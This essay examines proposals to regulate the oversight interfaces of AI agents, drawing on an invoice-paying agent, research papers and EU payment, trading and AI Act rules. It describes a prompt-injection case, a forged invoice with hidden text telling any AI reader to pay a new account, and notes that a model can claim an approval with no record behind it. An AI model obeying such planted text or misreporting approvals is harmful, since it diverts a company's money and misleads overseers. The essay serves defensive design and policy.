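# Regulating the interfaces through which people oversee AI agents

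## Oversight interfaces and the proposal to regulate them

An oversight interface is the set of displays, controls and records through which people observe and direct an AI agent. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes several steps and actions towards a goal with limited direct supervision. An agent can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot only suggests one. Companies now sell agents that write software, shop online and run office procedures. These companies have a commercial reason to provide some sort of oversight interface, since few customers want a program that can spend their money and that they cannot stop. In late 2025 six researchers at American and Korean universities proposed that regulators should decide part of what goes into these interfaces. They reasoned that a developer required to display something, or to offer a button for it, would first have to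 build the underlying function.

### An agent that pays invoices

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives by email from a packaging supplier. The agent opens it, finds the matching purchase order in the accounting software, looks up the supplier's bank details and pays £4,200.

The AI model only produces text. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. The scaffold shows the model the invoice. The model then writes a tool call, which is a structured request to other software (to look up an order number, for example), and the scaffold sends the request and shows the model the reply. This repeats until the model writes a final tool call asking the bank's software to make the payment. In a sensible design, only the scaffold holds the bank password. This matters for oversight because an ordinary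 programmer can restrict a permission held in ordinary software, log its use or require a person to press a button before it is used.

People disagree about how much of this a program must do to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, set entry thresholds instead of choosing a definition. Among other requirements, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls unaided and have write access to a computer, meaning that it could change things there as well as look at them. The accounts agent meets both requirements. A company could build it on a platform for automating business tasks, the index's largest category, with 13 of the 30 products.

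The oversight interface for the invoice-paying agent consists of displays, controls and records. A clerk in the accounts department sees a queue of invoices, each with an action trace, which is a step-by-step account of what the agent looked up and what it is about to do. The controls include an approval prompt, which holds any payment over £1,000 until somebody allows or refuses it. They also include a stop button and a standing rule, set in advance, that lets smaller payments to known suppliers go through without approval. The records are time-stamped logs of every tool call and every human click. Real screens often combine these parts. An approval prompt, for example, displays a payment and offers a control over it, and the clerk's answer goes into the log.

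The clerk is one of several people who oversee the accounts agent. A finance manager may review the work of five clerks' agents on a Friday afternoon. The auditor arrives months later and has only the logs. Staff at the firm that built the agent watch for faults across all their customers and may never see an individual invoice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists seven positions that a person can occupy, including setting the goal, confirming a transaction and investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information, workload and time. A law that required only "human oversight" of the accounts agent would not specify who must oversee it, what they must be shown or how long they must have to decide.

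It also matters who builds the interface. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, distinguishes between the model developer, who trains the model, the system deployer, who builds the larger system around it and provides the interface, and the user. (European Union law uses "deployer" differently, for the organisation that puts the system to use.) For the accounts agent, the developer might be a large AI laboratory and the deployer a firm that sells accounting software. An interface rule, meaning a legal or official requirement about what an oversight interface must show, allow or record, would then apply first to the software firm, which can rewrite its scaffold but cannot retrain the laboratory's model.

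### Where to stop a bad payment

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice that looks like the packaging supplier's but includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to pay into a new account. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read.

The software firm could add a monitor to the scaffold to scan each incoming document for planted instructions and block the payment if it finds any. This is a system-level safeguard, meaning a protection inside the agent's model or scaffold, and the clerk might never learn that it exists.

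The bank could require every payment request from an agent to carry an agent identifier, a tag that marks the request as coming from software and links it to the company responsible. Such identifiers are part of agent infrastructure, the shared systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with others. The identifier does little to help detect the fraud, but it lets the bank contact the company and gives investigators a way to trace the request.

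Another option is to intervene at the interface, by having the approval prompt show the clerk, next to the amount, that this account number differs from the one on the supplier's last twelve invoices.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares system-level measures to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. The analogy leaves out the interface, which could correspond to the dashboard and brake pedal.

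Each of the three has a different weakness. The monitor is often an AI model reading the same document as the agent, so the planted text may hijack both, a risk that Shavit and colleagues raise. An identifier is useless if the bank's software does not recognise it, so many parties need to adopt it at once. A single company can install the improved approval prompt and use it the same day, but it helps only if the clerk reads it.

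### From good practice to oversight layers

The proposal to regulate interfaces grew out of a short line of earlier work, most of which had no particular interest in screens.

Shavit and colleagues wrote when agents could complete only a limited range of real tasks, and they worried about how to assign blame for harm. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to make purchases, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Because each party could have prevented the harm, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues wanted a set of baseline practices so that people could later identify who had failed to follow them.

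They offered seven:

- check that the agent suits the task
- limit what it may do and require approval for weighty actions
- give it cautious defaults
- make its activity legible
- run an automatic monitor over it
- make its actions attributable to someone
- keep it interruptible

A user would see several of these on the screen. For legibility, they suggest a "ledger of actions", which is less burdensome than approval because nobody has to wait for it, and they add that actions left to later review should be easier to reverse. Interruption, as they define it, includes withdrawing one kind of access, such as financial credentials, so the clerk could cut off payments while the agent went on reading invoices. They worry that approvals could turn into a "rubber stamp", and they leave open whether deployers should have to show users the agent's reasoning.

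Much of that list has lasted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting and draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents names ten principles for managing the risks, including auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Casper and colleagues write that the evidence behind the ten principles varies considerably in maturity, and they describe the main report as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

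*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem from the perspective of a regulator, or of a bank on the other side of a transaction. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examines three ways of getting it. Agent identifiers show that an agent took part in an interaction, and possibly which agent it was. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen and need not involve storing data. Activity logs record inputs and outputs so that someone can reconstruct an incident later.

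Hardly any of this requires a user interface, but one measure does. They suggest that if monitoring flags an unusually large transaction, the deployer could pause the agent and verify that the user approved the transaction before resuming, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Verifying this requires a way to ask the user, so a measure designed for the people running the agent also needs an approval prompt. They also recognized that when an agent does a person's work, records about the agent are more or less records about the person. Partly for that reason, they did not call for immediate adoption.

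In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues describe what they call an oversight layer. It combines a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention with an interface through which the user, a manager reviewing employees' agents, or another automated system can intervene. Combining them seems right, because the monitor needs a way to alert someone, and a clerk with only the interface would have to find one odd payment among four hundred.

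Chan and colleagues expect some companies to build oversight layers without a law, because oversight makes agents more usable, but they doubt that the market will supply enough oversight. They point to social media, where users would like finer control over their feeds but the major companies have not provided it, possibly because sensational content brings in advertising money. A company that earns money on each transaction could likewise hesitate to let users restrict an agent's transactions. Chan and colleagues end by asking what government action would best encourage oversight layers.

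### The proposal to regulate the screen

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose regulating the user interfaces of AI agents in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, a short paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. This would complement earlier proposals, which they say concentrate on safeguards and infrastructure that users can neither see nor influence. Interface rules would impose requirements of transparency and behaviour that "then demand changes at the system and/or infrastructure levels". They expect these changes because elements of an interface correspond to functions of the underlying system, so a rule about an element should prompt work on the corresponding function.

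The proposal cites precedents from outside AI: the unsubscribe link in marketing emails, accessibility law, and the consent screens that European and Californian privacy law introduced. It does not cite as a precedent the EU's AI Act, which sets human-oversight duties for high-risk systems.

Regulating interfaces has a practical advantage that its proponents do not emphasize. A regulator with an ordinary customer account can at least see the interface, whereas the inside of an agent is hard for outsiders to inspect and its makers publish little. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

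To find out what there was to regulate, Feng and colleagues collected 22 agentic systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects. Each had to meet four criteria:

- the public can use it, or can at least read or watch a detailed account of how it works
- it is interactive software, with a graphical or command-line interface
- it works through two or more action-taking steps
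- it calls tools or executes actions

Three of the authors divided up the analysis, using a method from design research called visual thematic analysis. They read the papers, watched the demonstrations and tried the systems where they could, taking screenshots as they went. They pasted the screenshots onto a shared board, labelled each element with what it did, grouped the ones that did similar things and talked the groups over at weekly meetings. The result was six design patterns, meaning general solutions that recur across different products:

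1. Visible thoughts, plans and actions: the user can follow the agent's reasoning and steps in order, live or afterwards.
2. Mechanisms for control transfer: the user can pause or stop the agent, or take over the task.
3. Watch mode: in sensitive places such as banking sites, the user must supervise directly and the agent captures less information.
4. Customizable rule-based governance: the user writes standing rules, including rules about when the agent must ask for approval.
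5. Inspectable and editable agent memory: the user can read, correct and delete what the agent has stored.
6. Sandboxes for agents with low-level control of a computer: the screen shows that the agent is running in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain its actions) and whether the sandbox is still sound.

This is a reasonable way to build a catalogue, and Feng and colleagues call it a starting point, but its coverage is uneven. Six of the 22 systems are coding tools, and nine have accompanying academic papers. None is a business workflow platform that a finance department might use to run its payments, so the catalogue lacks the systems most like the accounts agent. It also leaves out the finance manager and the auditor, because all six patterns describe what one user sees and does.

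Regulators should start with the interface patterns that developers have the least reason to adopt on their own. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few report on the health of a sandbox, so sandbox health should come first. Regulators should also learn from the law on dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices that serve the company, by having designers help draft the rules and by testing how the rules affect real users. Finally, they should prepare evaluators, such as the national AI safety institutes, to check that required features exist and work as expected.

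The first recommendation fits poorly with the method, because a survey of existing screens has the least to offer on a feature that hardly any of them have. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question which measures of sandbox health to use and how to test a sandbox safely, and they warn that a poor measure could convince users that a broken sandbox is fine. They would also keep open the option of regulating the popular patterns, in case developers drop them for convenience, under market pressure or after an A/B test (a trial of two versions on different users).

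The larger gap is that Feng and colleagues do not test their central claim, that a rule about an interface changes the system beneath it. They catalogue interfaces and argue from them, but do not follow any developer through the work of complying with such a rule. Their screenshots establish that certain features exist and that several products share them. But a stop button that halts the payment run looks the same in a screenshot as one that only closes the window, so this evidence cannot show whether a legal duty to display a feature would lead developers to build the mechanism behind it.

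## How an interface rule changes the system behind it

Suppose a law requires every agent that makes payments to have a stop button. A firm that sells such an agent could comply in an afternoon by adding a button that closes the window while the payments continue, or it could spend several months making the button stop the payments. The proposal to regulate interfaces only works if firms do the months of work, which depends on what the rule requires, what a fake button would cost them and who checks.

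### From the button to the scaffold

A rule about a screen can lead to work on the software beneath it in four steps:

1. The rule requires a control, such as the stop button, or a display, such as a list of the day's payments.
2. A working control needs something that acts, and a truthful display needs data. For the button, some piece of software must be able to refuse the agent's next tool call. For the list, some piece of software must record each payment as it goes out.
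3. The scaffold or the shared infrastructure must supply these. The scaffold can hold back a payment request that it has not sent yet. Once the bank has the request, only the bank can cancel it, so a button that promises to recall payments needs a cancellation service at the bank's end.
4. Somebody tests the result, for example by pressing the button halfway through a run of 400 test invoices and then reading the bank statement.

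Any of these steps can fail. If the rule only requires the screen to show what the agent is doing, displaying "Processing invoices" satisfies it and requires almost no data.

Getting true data onto the screen is harder with AI agents than with older software. An accounting program has to look up a name before it can print one, but a language model can write "approved by the finance manager" whether or not any record of an approval exists, and the sentence looks the same either way. A rule for agents therefore has to specify where a displayed fact comes from, accepting the scaffold's own records but not the model's summary of them.

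Sometimes the firm does not control the part that would have to change, such as the bank's software. The firm might then display "status unknown", which is true but useless, or remove the payment feature. Removing the feature might be the safest outcome, but it is not what the rule was meant to achieve.

And a tester who looks only at the screen will pass the red button that closes the window.

### When a fake costs less

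A simple inequality shows when a firm that cares only about money would build the real mechanism:

b − v < f + pL

Here b is the cost of building it, and v is its value to the firm in extra sales or avoided trouble. On the other side, f is the cost of a fake, p is the chance that a test exposes the fake, and L is what the firm then loses in fines and customers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a real stop button costs £200,000 to build and brings in £50,000 of extra business. A fake costs £5,000, but exposure would cost the firm £1 million. The firm builds the real button only if p, the chance of exposure, is above 14.5%. If nobody ever tests stop buttons, p is close to zero and the fake is much cheaper.

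Real firms are not this cynical, and many engineers would refuse to ship a dead button. Still, the inequality shows what a regulator has to arrange. The law must require the display to be true or the control to work, because otherwise a firm with a dead button has broken no rule and L is small. A fake must cost the firm more than a real one once the risk of exposure is included. Someone must also run tests, because without them the firm faces no such risk.

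A regulator can also raise f by requiring a firm's list of payments to match the bank's records. A firm can easily fake the list if it holds the only record of the payments, but faking it is much harder if the firm has to falsify the bank's records too.

### Naming a feature or naming a result

A prescriptive rule requires a specific feature, such as a stop button on every screen of a payment agent's interface. A performance rule requires the firm to achieve a result and test for it. For example, it might require the agent to stop sending payments within two seconds of a stop command, even at twice its normal workload.

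The prescriptive version is easy to write and check, but it leaves everything behind the button to the firm's discretion. The performance version requires the firm to build whatever is needed to achieve the result, and the button can be any color. But the regulator needs a measure, a threshold and a testing method before it can write this kind of rule.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), part of European payment law, contains both kinds of rule. Much of it is prescriptive. When a customer pays online, the payment provider must normally ask for at least two of three kinds of proof (something the customer knows, has or is), and the process must produce a code that works only once.

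But a provider may skip all this for payments it rates as low-risk if its measured fraud stays under a limit. For credit transfers of up to €500, fraud may not exceed 0.005% of the value of that type of payment; for transfers of up to €100, the limit is 0.015%. The provider calculates the rate over rolling 90-day periods and has it audited every year. If the rate is over the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must go back to asking for proof.

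So a bank that gets good enough at detecting fraud in the background is allowed to remove a screen. A regulator could offer agent deployers the same bargain by requiring fewer approval prompts from those whose agents make few wrong payments. This works for banks partly because victims tend to notice missing money and complain, which makes fraud easy to count. But a company may never notice that its agent paid the right amount to the right supplier without anyone's authority.

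### Which agent paid, and on whose authority

Suppose a rule requires the accounts agent's screen to show which agent made each payment and on whose authority. The clerk might see: "£4,200 to the packaging supplier. Agent: invoices-7f3c. Authority: finance manager, approved suppliers only, up to £5,000, until 31 December."

An investigator would need more than the product's name to identify the agent. A company might run fifty copies of the same product, only one of which has read the fraudster's invoice with the hidden instruction. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for instances, each roughly one session with one user. It argues that existing credentials are too coarse. A user account only separates one user's activity from another's, and an API token (a kind of password for software) does not follow an agent from one service to the next.

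Their basic identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. It comes with or links to attributes such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created.

The bank can rely on such an identifier only if nobody has altered it in transit, forged it, or attached a genuine one to a different agent. Chan and colleagues suggest existing tools against each of these attacks: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and methods that bind an identifier to a particular output. The bank must also trust whoever issued the identifier, and cryptography cannot establish that trust. The attributes may also be out of date. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system's risks.

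The second half of the display, about authority, needs a record of delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build one out of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let a calendar app read somebody's flight bookings from an airline. In the accounts department it would go like this:

1. The finance manager logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a signed digital statement) about who she is.
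2. She registers the agent, which gets a token of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or how to revoke it.
4. The bank verifies the tokens before it accepts a payment request from the agent.

South and colleagues argue that writing the limits into the agent's instructions is not enough, because plain language is ambiguous and an attacker can override it. They would let the manager write "approved suppliers only" in ordinary words, have a language model translate this into a structured permission, and have her check the translation. Ordinary software then enforces the permission. The hidden text in the fraudster's invoice might still cause the model to request a payment to a new account, but the bank would refuse it because the permission doesn't cover that account.

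The interface proposal is most attractive here, because a line of text on a screen has led to a mechanism that stops a fraud. However, the rule as stated would not require anyone to build that mechanism. The scaffold already records which instance made each tool call, and the company's settings record who switched the agent on and with what limits. The software firm could truthfully display both facts without involving a bank or an identity provider.

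To get the shared infrastructure, the rule would have to require that the bank can confirm what the screen shows. That would be a big change for any agent that logs in with the clerk's password, because the bank records every payment it makes as the clerk's. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) makes a similar demand from a security perspective. It requires agents to have their own identities instead of impersonating users, and systems to check every action against both the agent's identity and its delegated authority. Confirming a record does not enforce it, however, and a screen can display a £5,000 limit that no software applies. The review *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by separating the delegation records that inform a decision from the services that enforce it.

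For some agents, nobody could yet make the display both true and checkable. If the accounts agent asks a second agent to confirm the supplier's details, and that agent asks a third, the third agent's authority should trace back to the finance manager. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain verify it back to the original human. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also lists, as future work, delegation records that stay intact when passed between tools and services. For now, a strict rule would in effect ban this kind of subcontracting.

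Meanwhile, companies are building parts of the infrastructure even without an interface rule. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user authorizes a transaction with a signed mandate tied to its contents, and a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants. The companies have a commercial motive, since merchants want to know that a purchase is genuine. *Provable Authority* also proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company records that govern employees. This would suit the accounts department, where a clerk should not be able to delegate authority she does not have.

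Governments could also bypass the interface and have financial institutions obtain identifiers from agents that make large payments, as Chan and colleagues suggest in *IDs for AI Systems*. Beyond that, they recommend only limited experiments, and they would let agents without identifiers keep using services, partly because an identifier that appears across many services could be used to track its user, as a cookie can. Some of this risk is avoidable. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, points out that linking an agent to a legal person does not have to make that person's name public.

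### Cancelling trades

Three laws are better tests of how an interface rule changes the system behind it than consent banners, the obvious precedent. Their texts separate what a person sees or presses from what the system must do, so we can ask whether the interface duty caused the change in the system or lawmakers ordered that change separately.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 requires these firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. It also requires them to be able to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, behind each order.

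The preamble links the two duties because a firm can withdraw orders effectively only if it always knows who or what is responsible for each one. A legal text therefore tied a control to the data it needs years before the interface proposal. The reasoning seems right to me, especially for partial cancellations.

A firm can cancel all its orders with one command, but to cancel only those from a faulty algorithm, it has to know which orders that algorithm placed.

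But the drafters made attribution a separate legal duty instead of leaving firms to work this out, and they added other duties. Firms must test the kill function and their other controls every year, at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. A firm that lets clients trade through its systems must give them unique identification codes. If those clients give their own clients access, the firm must be able to tell the order streams apart, though it need not know who is behind them. That could be a useful compromise for agents that delegate to other agents.

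The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to run a kill function of their own, which they use, for example, when a member cannot delete its own orders for technical reasons.

Article 12 is a performance rule that specifies what the firm must be able to do. It doesn't mention a button, and the firm can design the screen as it likes. The trading rules are therefore good evidence that a selective stop control needs attribution, but they don't show that a rule about a control would by itself have produced attribution.

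### Showing the payee

The payment regulation comes closer to an interface rule. Article 5 requires the provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. It also requires the one-time code to be specific to both, so that changing either one invalidates the code. Lawyers and banks call this dynamic linking.

A banking app can tie the code to a specific payment by calculating it from the amount, the payee's account number and a secret key on the phone. If malware swaps in another account number after the customer has approved the payment, the bank's own calculation gives a different code and the bank rejects the payment. The law requires the provider to display the payment information and also to protect it from tampering, so that what the customer sees is accurate.

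Of these duties, the one about the code had the most effect. If the article contained only the duty to inform the payer, a bank could comply by adding one line of text to its payment page, and the malware could still redirect the money. The duty about the code prevents this. It also affected the devices customers use. One question to the European Banking Authority (EBA) concerns hardware tokens with only number keys, which cannot calculate a code over a full account number because European account numbers contain letters. A duty to display the payee would not have created this difficulty.

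When an agent pays hundreds of invoices in a batch, the authentication code must be specific to the total and to the specified payees. In the European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, someone asks whether the payer has to be made aware of every payee. The same question could arise for a finance manager approving four hundred payments at once. However, the article might not apply to the accounts agent at all, because payment providers may skip strong authentication for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure.

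Of the three precedents, only the payment rules have much outcome data. The European Banking Authority (EBA) credits the authentication requirement with helping to reduce fraud (*EBA E-mail alert*, 2025). Fraud in 2024 was stable at about 0.002% of the value of transactions, although the total rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, according to a press release from the EBA and the European Central Bank (*Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud*, 2025). The two institutions find that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent, especially with cards.

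These figures cover the whole package of proofs, codes and monitoring, so they do not isolate the display's effect. They do show a limit of these measures, because the EBA and ECB report a rise in fraud that manipulates the payer, such as persuading someone to send money to a criminal. A customer can approve such a payment even when the screen shows the true amount and payee and the code matches, and a clerk who trusts a forged invoice could do the same.

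### A setting in the browser

California's browser law, *AB 566*, works in the opposite order. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits businesses from developing or maintaining a browser without a setting that sends an opt-out preference signal, which tells each website that the user does not want it to sell or share their personal information. The setting must be easy for an ordinary person to find and configure, as the law firm Orrick reports in *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025).

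The law firm BCLP explains in *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) that California's privacy law already required websites to recognise these signals, but browser developers did not have to offer them. People had a right to opt out, but without the signal they had to do so site by site, which was tedious.

So the interface duty did not create the machinery on the websites. It will require a small change, in that browser developers must write the code that sends the signal, and it should lead to much wider use of the existing machinery. The law also keeps the two responsibilities separate, since a browser developer is not liable when a website ignores the signal. The duty has not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure its results. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) notes that some browsers already offer the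 setting.

In all three laws, then, separate technical duties require the larger changes behind the interface. That counts against the strong version of the proposal, in which a rule about the interface is enough to bring about those changes. It is still defensible to make the weaker claim that deciding what a person must be able to see or stop is a good way to work out which technical duties to write.

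### Which rules to write first

Feng and colleagues advise starting with the patterns that developers have the least reason to adopt, and the inequality supports this up to a point. A firm will build the real mechanism anyway if it earns the firm more than it costs, so a rule has the most effect where v is small.

But where v is small, only the fear of exposure keeps the firm honest. Regulators who follow this advice therefore start where firms are most tempted to fake compliance, and the advice works only if the tests there are good. California's browser law meets this condition, because anyone can set up a website and check whether the signal arrives. Sandbox health, which Feng and colleagues would put first, does not yet meet the condition, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

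Requiring the interface to show which agent made a payment, and on whose authority, looks like a better place to start. The software firm has little reason to pay for this itself, because much of the benefit goes to banks, suppliers and investigators. A tester can check the display by comparing it with the bank's records. The rule would have to begin with payments that involve a single agent, given the state of the standards for longer chains of agents.

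When deciding which features to require first, a regulator should consider how much harm each would prevent as well as developers' incentives, since developers sometimes leave a feature out because it does nothing useful.

Judging incentives by what is already on the screen can also mislead regulators. Firms have a good reason to include a stop button, because customers can see it before they buy, but a much weaker reason to make it work, because customers find out whether it stops the payments only when something has gone wrong. Under Feng and colleagues' test, the stop button is a low priority for regulation because it is popular. The mechanism behind the button would be a high priority if regulators applied the same test to it.

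## Oversight duties in existing law and official guidance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the oversight interfaces of some AI agents, although nobody has to comply with it until December 2027. It applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes tools for hiring staff and assessing creditworthiness. Developers must design such a system "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs.

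The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For the accounts agent, the software firm is the provider and the company that pays its suppliers is the deployer.

But the accounts agent is probably not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine categories by what they do. One category covers invoice-paying agents like this one, and these count as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, so it makes a better example. Suppose a company's recruiter oversees an agent that reads 600 applications for a warehouse job, ranks the candidates, invites the top 20 to an interview and emails a rejection to everyone else.

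### What the overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer to do:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. Suppose the agent fails to open 40 of the CVs and ranks those candidates last. The recruiter can notice this only if the scaffold records the failed tool calls and the screen shows them beside the ranking.
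2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny. The provider might put a warning on the screen. A more serious attempt would have the recruiter score a few CVs before seeing the agent's ranking.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 72 is no use to a recruiter who doesn't know what the agent was scoring, or whether the difference between 72 and 70 means anything.
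4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. Moving a candidate up the list is easy, but nobody can unsend a rejection email, so the scaffold might have to hold each one for a day.
5. Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state. If the recruiter presses stop after 11 of the 20 invitations have gone out, the provider must already have worked out what a safe state would be.

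Article 14 is closer to the interface proposal than the trading, payment and browser rules are, because it starts from what a person must be able to see and do. Meeting most of those requirements takes work on the scaffold. Article 14 also rules out the easiest way to fake compliance, which is a stop button that closes the window while the agent keeps running.

The trading rules set figures for alerts and tests, but Article 14 sets none for how quickly an agent must stop or how many bad rankings a recruiter should be able to catch. The provider also has to enable the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Nannini and colleagues infer from this phrase that the law does not always require a person to approve an action in advance. Whether approval is required depends on how much risk remains after other precautions, which the provider assesses.

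The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

Article 14 also lets providers avoid some of the engineering. They may build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of the recruitment agent could advise its customers to check a sample of rejections every Friday instead of making the scaffold hold the rejection emails. Whether that would be enough depends on the risks, but it shows how a provider could respond to the duty to make a system overseeable by adding instructions to the manual.

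### The manual and the recruiter

This law requires providers to supply instructions for use that are complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. The instructions must cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14.

The deployer's main duty under *Article 26* (European Commission) is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A temp who is not allowed to overrule the ranking would not qualify. A senior recruiter with ten minutes to review 600 applications arguably would not either, because she lacks support. If the deployer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider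 and the authorities.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that there is a gap between these duties, because providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to achieve it, but deployers do not have to carry out the measures. They acknowledge that deployers must follow the instructions for use, but doubt that this general duty extends to setting up complex oversight mechanisms.

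This conclusion looks too strong. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take technical and organisational steps to follow the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". It would be odd to protect deployers' freedom in how they implement the measures if they could ignore the measures altogether.

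The practical worry remains, though, because the deployer's duty is only as strict as the provider's instructions. If recruiters are instructed to "review rankings regularly", almost any amount of review complies. A provider that writes demanding instructions also makes its product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

### Which agents are high-risk

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. On its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose AI models cover agents, but calls its thinking on them "only preliminary".

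An agent can therefore become high-risk in the same two ways as any other system. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. Or its intended use can fall within one of eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit
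- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

How much an agent can do unsupervised does not affect whether it is high-risk. Autonomy matters only afterwards, when the provider decides how much oversight a high-risk system needs. An agent that pays out millions of pounds of its owner's money can therefore fall outside Article 14, even though the article covers a much simpler agent that sorts CVs. This makes sense for a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves many of the agents that the interface proposal was written for outside Article 14. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, agents that write code, answer customers or manage somebody's email are mostly subject to lighter transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI.

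General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because the same assistant can summarise a meeting and rank job candidates. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the instructions explain how to connect the assistant to a database of applicants.

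So a provider that is careful and consistent can keep its assistant out of the high-risk category. If an employer uses the assistant to rank candidates anyway, it changes the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider must then normally help by handing over technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

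The employer would then have to give its recruiters a working stop control for an agent whose scaffold it cannot rewrite. It could try to build a layer around the assistant or stop using the assistant for hiring. The law may be meant to produce the second outcome, but that depends on authorities finding out how thousands of employers use a tool they bought for something else.

Business platforms face the same problem from the seller's side, since they cannot know in advance what customers will build on them. Nannini and colleagues suggest that the operator should either exclude hiring, credit and similar uses in both the contract and the software, or design for the strictest duties it can foresee. An exclusion in the software is more convincing than one in the contract, and it would be a system-level safeguard that a firm adopted to avoid an interface duty.

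A firm cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding an approval prompt. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk because it does not change what the system is for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

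### Later dates and an unfinished standard

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in summer 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply that August. The duties for systems in the eight listed areas now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's timeline, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. There is therefore no record yet of how firms comply with Article 14 or whether it helps overseers catch more mistakes.

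Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that the article lacks. Companies do not have to use them, but once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it complies with the corresponding part of the Act.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 for public enquiry until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In April, Nannini and colleagues described a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight, so oversight has since become a separate part of the standard.

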